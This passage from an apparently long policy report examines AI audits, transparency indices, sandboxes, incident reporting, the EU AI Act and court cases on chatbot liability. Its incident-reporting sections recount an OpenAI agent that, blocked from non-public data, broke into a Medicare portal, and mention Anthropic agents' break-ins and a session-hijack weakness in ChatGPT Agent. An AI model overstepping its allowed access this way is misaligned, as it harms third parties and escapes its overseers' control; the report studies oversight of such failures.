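Generative tools would be harder to audit this way. An auditor needs a decision or a score to calculate an impact ratio, and a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant provides neither. The auditor can calculate a ratio when an employer asks the chatbot to rank applicants, but an annual audit could be out of date within weeks if the vendor changed the model or the employer reworded its instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias in language models' résumé screening reversed direction between model generations and depended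 on the prompt.

But the employers would have the same incentives with generative tools. Companies that can decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, and that risk a lawsuit if they publish bad results, will publish few such results.

### How much AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies that develop the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check what each company has disclosed about its flagship model against 100 indicators and award a point for each one met. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators about the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use.

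The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though harder indicators may explain part of these drops.

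The index has changed what companies publish. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues don't measure whether any company then made a model safer, and a company could earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice that it went on using.

Customers may influence companies' transparency more than the ranking does. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers, possibly because a business can demand information before it signs a contract. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

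No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a high test score reflects memorised answers.

### Company filings, registers, labels and incident counts

Investors can act on what companies disclose by selling their shares. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, mentioned AI as a material risk in their annual filings in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The count measures only what companies published. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, and a warning that AI "may produce inaccurate results" would fit almost any of them. An investor could learn more from how many bad outputs a company found last year and what it did about them.

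Public algorithm registers list the automated tools that government bodies use. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, and the Netherlands has a national register. New York City publishes a similar list every year. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026), which quotes a city spokesperson who was pleased that this year's list documented a record number. More entries could mean better reporting or more algorithms. In all three places, the number of entries measures publication, not whether an agency fixed or dropped a tool. Someone who has lost benefits can learn from a register that a tool exists, but still needs to find out whether it affected the agency's decision and where to appeal.

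The AI Act's labelling duties have applied in the EU since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the labels make companies improve their systems, and counting labels would again measure only disclosure. A label can make readers more careful, but it doesn't show them which statements are wrong. The exemption may also encourage publishers to have an employee merely glance at each text, which often misses errors.

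Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures come from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage and leaves out reports that companies make confidentially to governments. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. If use of AI had doubled over the year, for example, the rate of incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. A database also cannot include an incident before someone notices it, and nobody noticed Anthropic's January break-in until August.

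Disclosing a single incident has nevertheless changed behaviour in at least one important case. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI with the same kind of system and the means to check it, searched its own test records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Detailed accounts of how something went wrong may therefore do more good than yearly totals, even if few members of the public read them.

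### Who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see

An outside audit can make public disclosure more effective because readers don't have to take the organisation's word for what it publishes. How much it helps depends on the auditor's independence and access.

| | Self-audit | Paid outside audit | Audit with legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The organisation | Usually the organisation | A legislature or public body |
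| What the auditor can see | Anything the organisation holds | What the client and its vendor agree to share | Whatever the law lets the auditor demand |
| Main weakness | Staff judge their own work | The auditor hopes for repeat business | Public bodies may lack money or expertise |
| Example | Anthropic's search of its test records | A Local Law 144 audit | The Comptroller's audit of the city department |

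Self-audits are often the quickest way to find a fault, but the organisation decides when to look and what to publish. Outside audits add a second opinion, though the client usually pays for it, as with ISO certification. Auditors working under New York City's Local Law 144 had serious trouble getting data, according to Groves and colleagues, because the law places duties on employers while the vendors hold the models. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

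Better access can change an audit's findings. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an independent audit of a partly automated hiring service run by the city of Barcelona. The auditors had five years of real decisions and followed applicants through the whole process, including the stages that people handled. They found disparities that were not visible in the overall figures, and results that changed over time. An auditor who saw only one year's totals for the software would probably have missed both.

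Some public bodies can demand access. Groves and colleagues mention regulators in Australia and the Netherlands that can audit algorithms. The Comptroller's review of New York's enforcement shows what such an auditor can do, although it examined a city department and not an algorithm. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read internal records and made test calls, and the department then promised specific changes. Those promises are better evidence of changed behaviour than anything in the hiring audits, though it is not yet clear how many the department will keep.

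The strongest evidence that audits can reduce harm comes from outside AI. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in which Esther Duflo and other economists changed how pollution auditors worked in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more honest and the factories polluted less. A government could apply the same rules to AI audits, although bias is harder to measure than pollution and the standard for an acceptable result is less clear.

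### Illinois's audits of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

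According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Illinois law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

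This avoids some of New York City's mistakes. Revenue and computing power are much easier to verify than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score, so a developer will find it harder to declare itself exempt. Reports will also go to the state, which can see immediately who has failed to send one. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets terms for auditors' access, which could help them avoid the difficulty that auditors in New York had getting data.

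But the developer still hires its own auditor. The law also requires each developer to write its own safety framework, so an auditor could find that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule covers companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. A bad audit would hurt a company mainly through the reactions of customers, investors and other regulators who read it. Nobody can measure the audits' effect before the first reports appear in 2028.

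### Trade secrets, security and box-ticking

Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The objection is reasonable for a model's weights or the exact mix of its training data, but much weaker for error rates or impact ratios, which describe a system's results and reveal little about how to copy it. An auditor can also examine secret material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although a developer with a more valuable model may have more to lose.

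Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Illinois allows redaction for such reasons. Readers of a redacted report have to trust whoever saw the full version, as with METR's work at Anthropic. One answer is to give the unredacted report to a public body that can act on it. Many of the Transparency Index's indicators also cover information that poses little security risk, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or keeps a public record of changes to its model.

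Plenty of evidence from New York supports the objection that audits become box-ticking. Wright and colleagues propose several changes, including extending the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it, and having employers send their audits to one public collection in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues would also make employers keep old audits online, because many had replaced them with new ones at the same web address.

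Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. That would give the audit consequences, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 would have even more reason to hide it or choose more flattering data. The city would do better to have auditors send it their results directly, and to recheck some of them, before setting a minimum.

Audits may also help before anyone publishes them. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers stop, measure their results and ask whether they need the software at all. This can happen even if no job seeker finds a report, but an employer that has declared itself exempt has no need to measure anything.

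## Whether working with regulators improves control

Companies will often show a regulator information they would never publish, because the regulator can keep it confidential and offer something in return. New York's hiring law gave employers no benefit for posting a bad audit, and few posted one. Cooperation with regulators is more of an exchange, and it takes four main forms.

| Form | What the company gives | What the company gets | What the regulator gets |
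|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Details of a product and its test results | Advice, and sometimes relaxed rules | An early look at new technology |
| Testing before release | Access to an unreleased model | Free work by expert testers | Knowledge of what the model can do |
| Code of practice | Staff time and a promise to follow the code | A say in the wording and an accepted way to show compliance | Detailed rules that it could not easily write alone |
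| Incident reporting | Prompt news of its own failures | Often just the avoidance of a fine | A chance to warn others and demand repairs |

In the first three, the company gets much of its benefit from taking part, whether or not its system becomes safer. Evidence about safety has to come from what happens afterwards, which few regulators have measured.

### What sandbox evaluations have measured

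A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The firm applies by describing the product and its risks. If the regulator accepts the application, the two agree on limits, such as a maximum number of customers, and on what the firm will record. After the trial, the regulator may let the firm expand, ask for changes or withdraw the special terms.

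Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox for financial firms in 2016. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used the fact that firms entered in successive groups to estimate the sandbox's effects. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, that their chance of raising any capital rose by half, and that they were more likely to survive. This is careful work on funding, but it doesn't measure safety. A lender whose software misjudged every part-time worker could still raise more capital and survive, especially if investors took its place in the sandbox as a sign that the regulator had checked the software.

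The FCA now runs a similar scheme for AI, called AI Live Testing. The first group had seven firms, including NatWest and Monzo, and the FCA (2026) chose eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, to start in April 2026. Their systems include AI agents that make payments, tools that look for money laundering and software that explains credit scores to customers. *Live Updates*, an unofficial tracker of financial rules, lists three phases: discovery, a check of the firm's own framework, and tests of the AI system. The FCA and Advai, an AI testing specialist, advise the firms on managing risks and monitoring the system once customers are using it.

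Unlike many regulators, the FCA (2025) promised an evaluation from the start and plans to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. So far it has reported that applications to its older sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, which shows that firms want the help. The evaluation would be much more informative about control if it included, for example, how many wrong payments per thousand a bank's agent made before and after the FCA's advice, and how long the bank took to notice them. Even then, it would cover at most 15 firms, all of which volunteered.

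Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. Its staff work through a project's legal problems with the organisation, without relaxing any rules, and then publish a report that others can use. In one project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The agency and the authority concluded that the agency could lawfully use such a model, but that its right to train one on past claimants' data was doubtful. The project is a good example of finding a problem early, though the problem was legal and not a wrong prediction. The consultancy Agenda Kaupang evaluated the scheme in 2023 and found that both participants and the authority had learned from it. However, participants who feel better informed may still make as many mistakes.

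Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested working systems more directly, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, concluded that organisations seldom have suitable test data and that testers should examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answers. For instance, an HR assistant may retrieve an old leave policy and still give the right answer by luck. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the 17 systems went on to make fewer errors than others.

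### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah could yield better evidence, because a doctor checks individual decisions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the checks loosen in stages.

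| Patients | What the physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Stops an error before it reaches the patient |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Finds an error, perhaps in time to call the patient |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Reveals common faults |

If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious errors. After 500 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician catches every serious error. A physician who catches half of them would need 1,000 clean cases to reach the same 0.6% bound.

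The weekly sample is weaker. To use invented numbers, if the system treats 200 patients a week and makes one serious error in 500 decisions, it would make a serious error about every two and a half weeks. If the physician checks 20 cases a week, they would see one about every six months.

A few changes would let Utah learn more from the same patients. To guard against automation bias, a second physician could choose a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. Pregnancy rules out some acne creams, and a reviewer who reads only the AI's notes might not realise that the AI never asked about it. Calling patients a month later would catch some of these cases. The state could also decide in advance what error rate would delay the next stage. Doctors make mistakes with acne too, and without a group of patients who see a doctor in the usual way, nobody can tell whether the AI makes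 more.

### Government tests before release

Governments have some knowledge that companies lack, particularly about weapons. In a pre-release test, the developer gives government testers, such as Britain's AISI, access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to show what it can do. The testers try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, then report their findings to the developer. The developer fixes what it can and decides whether to release the model.

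The best public evidence that working with regulators leads to repairs comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had early access to the tool and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown weaknesses that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

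In that case outsiders detected a fault and the developer stopped it, which are two of the three parts of effective control. But OpenAI chose which cases to describe, and no one can tell from the number of weaknesses repaired how many remain. Testers also have limited time. If a weakness takes an expert 40 hours to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up in any hour, the expert has only a 39% chance of finding it in 20 hours (1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>) and needs 120 hours for a 95% chance. A government that gets a model the week before its launch may learn little more than the developer already knew.

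Testing before release also comes too late for accidents during development, such as the 2026 break-ins. To prevent those, a government would have to inspect the test environment before the developer used it, which is much more intrusive than borrowing a finished model.

### Codes that companies help to write

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of large models, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this in some other way.

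It makes sense for regulators to work with developers, who know more than officials about which tests are workable. Working together also gives developers a chance to weaken a rule before it takes effect. Outsiders can check for this by comparing successive drafts, but a company's influence may begin before the first draft, when experts decide which demands are realistic.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. As with algorithm registers, that number measures only participation. A regulator could sample AI-generated images from the signatories' services each month and count how many still carried a readable label after somebody cropped them and posted them elsewhere. The same count for companies that had not signed would help to show whether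 the code made a difference.

### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

Incident reporting means companies disclosing bad news about themselves, so most governments that want it make it compulsory. The company has to notice the incident, decide whether it meets the legal definition, and tell the right office in time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's code for general-purpose models sets several deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

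A break-in in Australia shows the uses and limits of such deadlines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below come mainly from emails released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

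| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
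| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

If a 72-hour reporting deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. A 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI's team wrote anything down. A weekly search of the agents' records, if it reliably recognised a break-in, would have cut that delay by about 47 days, more than either deadline would have saved.

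Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Reporting rules do little to encourage such searches, because the deadline for reporting usually depends on when a company learns of an incident. A regulator could fix this by requiring searches at set intervals and asking companies to report how many runs they searched and how many incidents they found.

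The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not have counted. The American laws also require reports to go to state officials in California and New York, so Services Australia would still have had to wait for somebody to tell it about the break-in. Meanwhile, the vulnerability in its portal would have stayed open to other attackers.

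OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving Australia a full account. It later accepted that it should have shared its early findings, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its wish to get the facts right is understandable, since a report written within three days will often contain mistakes. EU cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring important companies and public bodies to give a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI developer could do the same. "One of our agents got into this server, and we don't yet know what it read" would have been enough for Services Australia to start work.

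The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email, which described a "security vulnerability", went to an inbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a novel incident like this one. Shortening the companies' deadline to 72 hours achieves little if a report then takes nine days to pass between government offices.

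The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour that doesn't involve breaking into a system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers have accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They plan to create a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to do those checks would come from. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law suggests the question is fair.

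### The EU's timetable and its questions to two developers

The EU has the broadest AI law, the AI Act, and has had to postpone part of it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, a 2026 package of amendments called the omnibus thinned the Act and delayed a core part of it. The table gives the main dates after the change. The dates for high-risk systems come from European Parliament Research's official timeline.

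| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and the main rules on chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for areas such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

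The omnibus delayed the hiring and education rules by 16 months and the product rules by 12, which gave companies time to wait for the technical standards. If biased software rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant may have no claim to the human oversight that the Act originally required by then, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the agents that broke into other organisations. It sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the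 use of their models.

The Commission has not opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open one in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $500 million, that would be $15 million, or 15 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

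The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies' argument prevails, the EU's main AI law will not cover some of the most serious known failures of control until the model involved is on sale.

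### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971. A rule may be worth millions to a company and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the company puts far more effort into shaping it. Capture can happen without bribes if officials hope for a better-paid job at the company, or hear so much about a technical risk from its engineers that they come to share the engineers' view of it.

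All four forms of cooperation create openings for this. The FCA presents AI Live Testing as support for both safety and innovation, and says it will rely on its existing rules instead of adding new ones for AI. That may be a sensible policy, but an agency that has promised to help firms launch AI products will find it awkward to publish evidence that some of those products harm customers. Australia's review proposes exchanging staff with AI companies and encouraging them to set up research in the country, which it expects to increase the government's leverage. This could instead reduce the government's leverage, since a government that has welcomed a company's laboratory and jobs has more to lose from a dispute.

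Those who favour close cooperation reply that a regulator without access learns too late. The Australian review itself notes that developers have the best view of how their models behave. Services Australia had no way of knowing that an AI agent had been in its portal, and the victims Anthropic reached about its break-ins hadn't noticed anything either. Distance from industry doesn't make a regulator effective. New York City's consumer department, which lacked expertise in AI, missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found.

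Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about what a regulator can do with what it learns. Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that cooperation works best when the regulator can respond to bad faith with increasingly severe penalties, because companies then have a reason to be honest while the regulator is still cooperating. They also proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that these groups could object if it was too lenient. The AI Office's conduct this autumn fits their account of cooperation backed by penalties. It started with documents that the companies volunteered, found them inadequate, and had the legal power to demand more.

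Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder, because few developers would give a campaign group the details of a security flaw. A government could instead clear a small number of outside specialists to read such material. It could also separate the officials who advise a firm from those who decide whether to punish it, and make staff wait a year or two before joining a company they have supervised. The waiting period would make hiring harder in a field with so few experts, because some will turn down a government job that limits their next one.

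### What a convincing study would compare

Most evaluations of cooperation cover only the firms that took part. Those firms volunteered, and the regulator then chose among them, so they were probably more careful than average to begin with. If their systems cause less harm, that may not be due to the scheme at all.

When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could test whether taking part improves control by choosing firms at random and also following those not chosen. The same outside assessors would check both groups' systems a year later, without knowing which firms had been in the sandbox. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors shows that a regulator can run a similar test with real companies.

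The size of the study needed depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose a sandbox halves the rate of bad answers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, assessors would have to check about 47,000 answers in each group. They would have to check more if bad answers were concentrated in a few firms, as they probably would be. If each group had only seven or eight firms, checking more answers could not make up for the shortage of firms.

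Planting errors is more practical. The assessors could insert the same ten wrong answers into every firm's system and record how many the firm noticed, how long it took to withdraw them, and what share of affected test accounts received a correction. This would directly measure how well firms detect, stop and correct errors, and a few dozen firms might be enough to show a large difference. The FCA would need several more rounds of AI Live Testing to include that many firms, but it could start recording these figures in the next round.

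Reporting laws are harder to study because they cover every large developer at once, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can still compare the months before and after New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The number of reports would be a poor measure of harm, as are the totals in incident databases. It would be more informative to measure how long it takes to discover an incident and how long after that the victim hears of it. In the Medicare case, discovery took at most 54 days, and at least 29 more passed before the victim heard.

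## When organisations are liable for what their AI says or does

A fine for late reporting goes to the state, so a person who loses money or reputation because of an AI system's false answer usually has to bring a claim for compensation. The company may reply that nobody could have predicted what the system would write.

An early version of this defence failed in Canada in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline had argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the answer linked to Air Canada's policy, which ruled out applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

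The British Columbia tribunal that heard this small claim found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Lawyers still cite the decision, but it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt had used it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The tribunal therefore never had to deal with an answer that the company's engineers couldn't explain.

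### Five legal routes and one defence

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The table lists it with four other routes to liability. The details differ between countries, and the last row describes the new EU rules.

| Route | What the claimant has to show | Is unpredictability a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A false statement, made without reasonable care, that the claimant relied on and lost by | Only if reasonable care would not have prevented the error |
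| Defamation | A false statement that harms the claimant's reputation and, in some countries, fault | Often in the United States; not against a German order to stop |
| Unfair competition | A misleading commercial statement that could influence customers | Not against a German order to stop |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Yes, if a careful company would not have foreseen this kind of harm |
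| Product liability | A defective product that caused a type of damage the law covers | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

A company's defence that it could not have foreseen an AI error depends largely on how precisely the court defines what it should have foreseen. Negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact event. A company that knows its chatbot's error rate can predict roughly how many wrong answers it will give, even if no engineer could have predicted that it would tell a particular employee that parental leave needs no notice. The defence is therefore weak for ordinary hallucinations, but stronger for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

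### The clinic whose chatbot invented specialists

Aesthetify, a German company that offers Botox and other beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked it whether the two managing directors, known in the media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes. In reply to two more questions it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. Each of the three answers ended by offering an appointment.

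A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company switched the chatbot off at once. It then had its IT contractor instruct the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt* (German for "medical specialist") and add a filter that removed the word from answers. The company admitted the mistake but would not sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat it. The association sued and won. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of the company's main arguments.

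| Aesthetify's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot worked autonomously, so nobody decided what it would say | The company decided to use it and could set limits on its answers |
| Nobody can tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard caused the error | An answer can be the company's conduct even if outsiders can't trace how it arose |
| The company had supplied only correct texts and could not have foreseen the answers | Patients were likely to ask about titles, and a careful company would have expected a possible hallucination |
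| Consumers know that chatbots make mistakes and will check the doctors' profiles | There is no evidence of such general knowledge, and many people trust a computer's answer more |

The judges relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, treated the output of a program that drafts contracts as its operator's own act. They conceded that the contract program assembled passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but they thought this made no difference because in both cases a company had chosen to answer customers by machine. The chatbot was also not a "third party" whose misconduct the company only had to monitor. The law firm Härting explains that the deciding factor is whether the operator is responsible for the tool and has enough influence over it.

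The court cited Aesthetify's easy fix of the chatbot after the complaint as proof of that influence. This is the weaker part of the reasoning, because blocking a word already known to cause trouble shows little about errors that nobody has found yet. The court dealt with this by adding that patients choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously care about qualifications, so the company should have tested that question before launch. An obscure question would be a harder case. The judges also left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

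The order covers the three false descriptions and €260 in costs. Aesthetify could be fined up to €250,000 for breaking the order, but only if it is at fault. Unpredictability could matter again here, since a company that had taken every reasonable precaution might avoid the fine. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

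### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google places AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. In January 2026 somebody searched for a Munich publisher's online shop. Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the search, and the overview then described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with companies accused of luring people into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

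The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days later a search still produced similar text. On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims.

German law treats people who make a harmful statement differently from those who only help spread it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long put search engines in the second group, so they have to act only after somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges put Google in the first group for three reasons. The overview had its own wording and structure, including a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. More importantly, it contained claims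 that none of the linked pages made. And if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have had nobody to hold responsible for the rest, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

Google relied on the privilege that the Federal Court of Justice had given search engines in 2018. That court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't investigate the truth of millions of pages by strangers. LG München I accepted this for lists of links but not for overviews, because people can search without them and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. An older ruling on autocomplete didn't help Google either, since a suggested search term is not an answer.

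At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The overview likewise made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be wrong. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. Their view of how people read fits the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, in which people seldom opened the sources.

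The publishers lost on two claims. The overview had stated that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it, and they offered no evidence. They also wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview said this. Readers might have concluded it, but a court can't forbid an opinion readers form for themselves.

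By the hearing, Google's system was producing a different text, which warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. Google argued that this removed the danger of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had signed no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly, on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google said it would appeal. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, which they did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. If a higher court decides that the duty starts only with a complaint, victims will still have to find the false statement themselves.

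### Perfume imitations in Berlin

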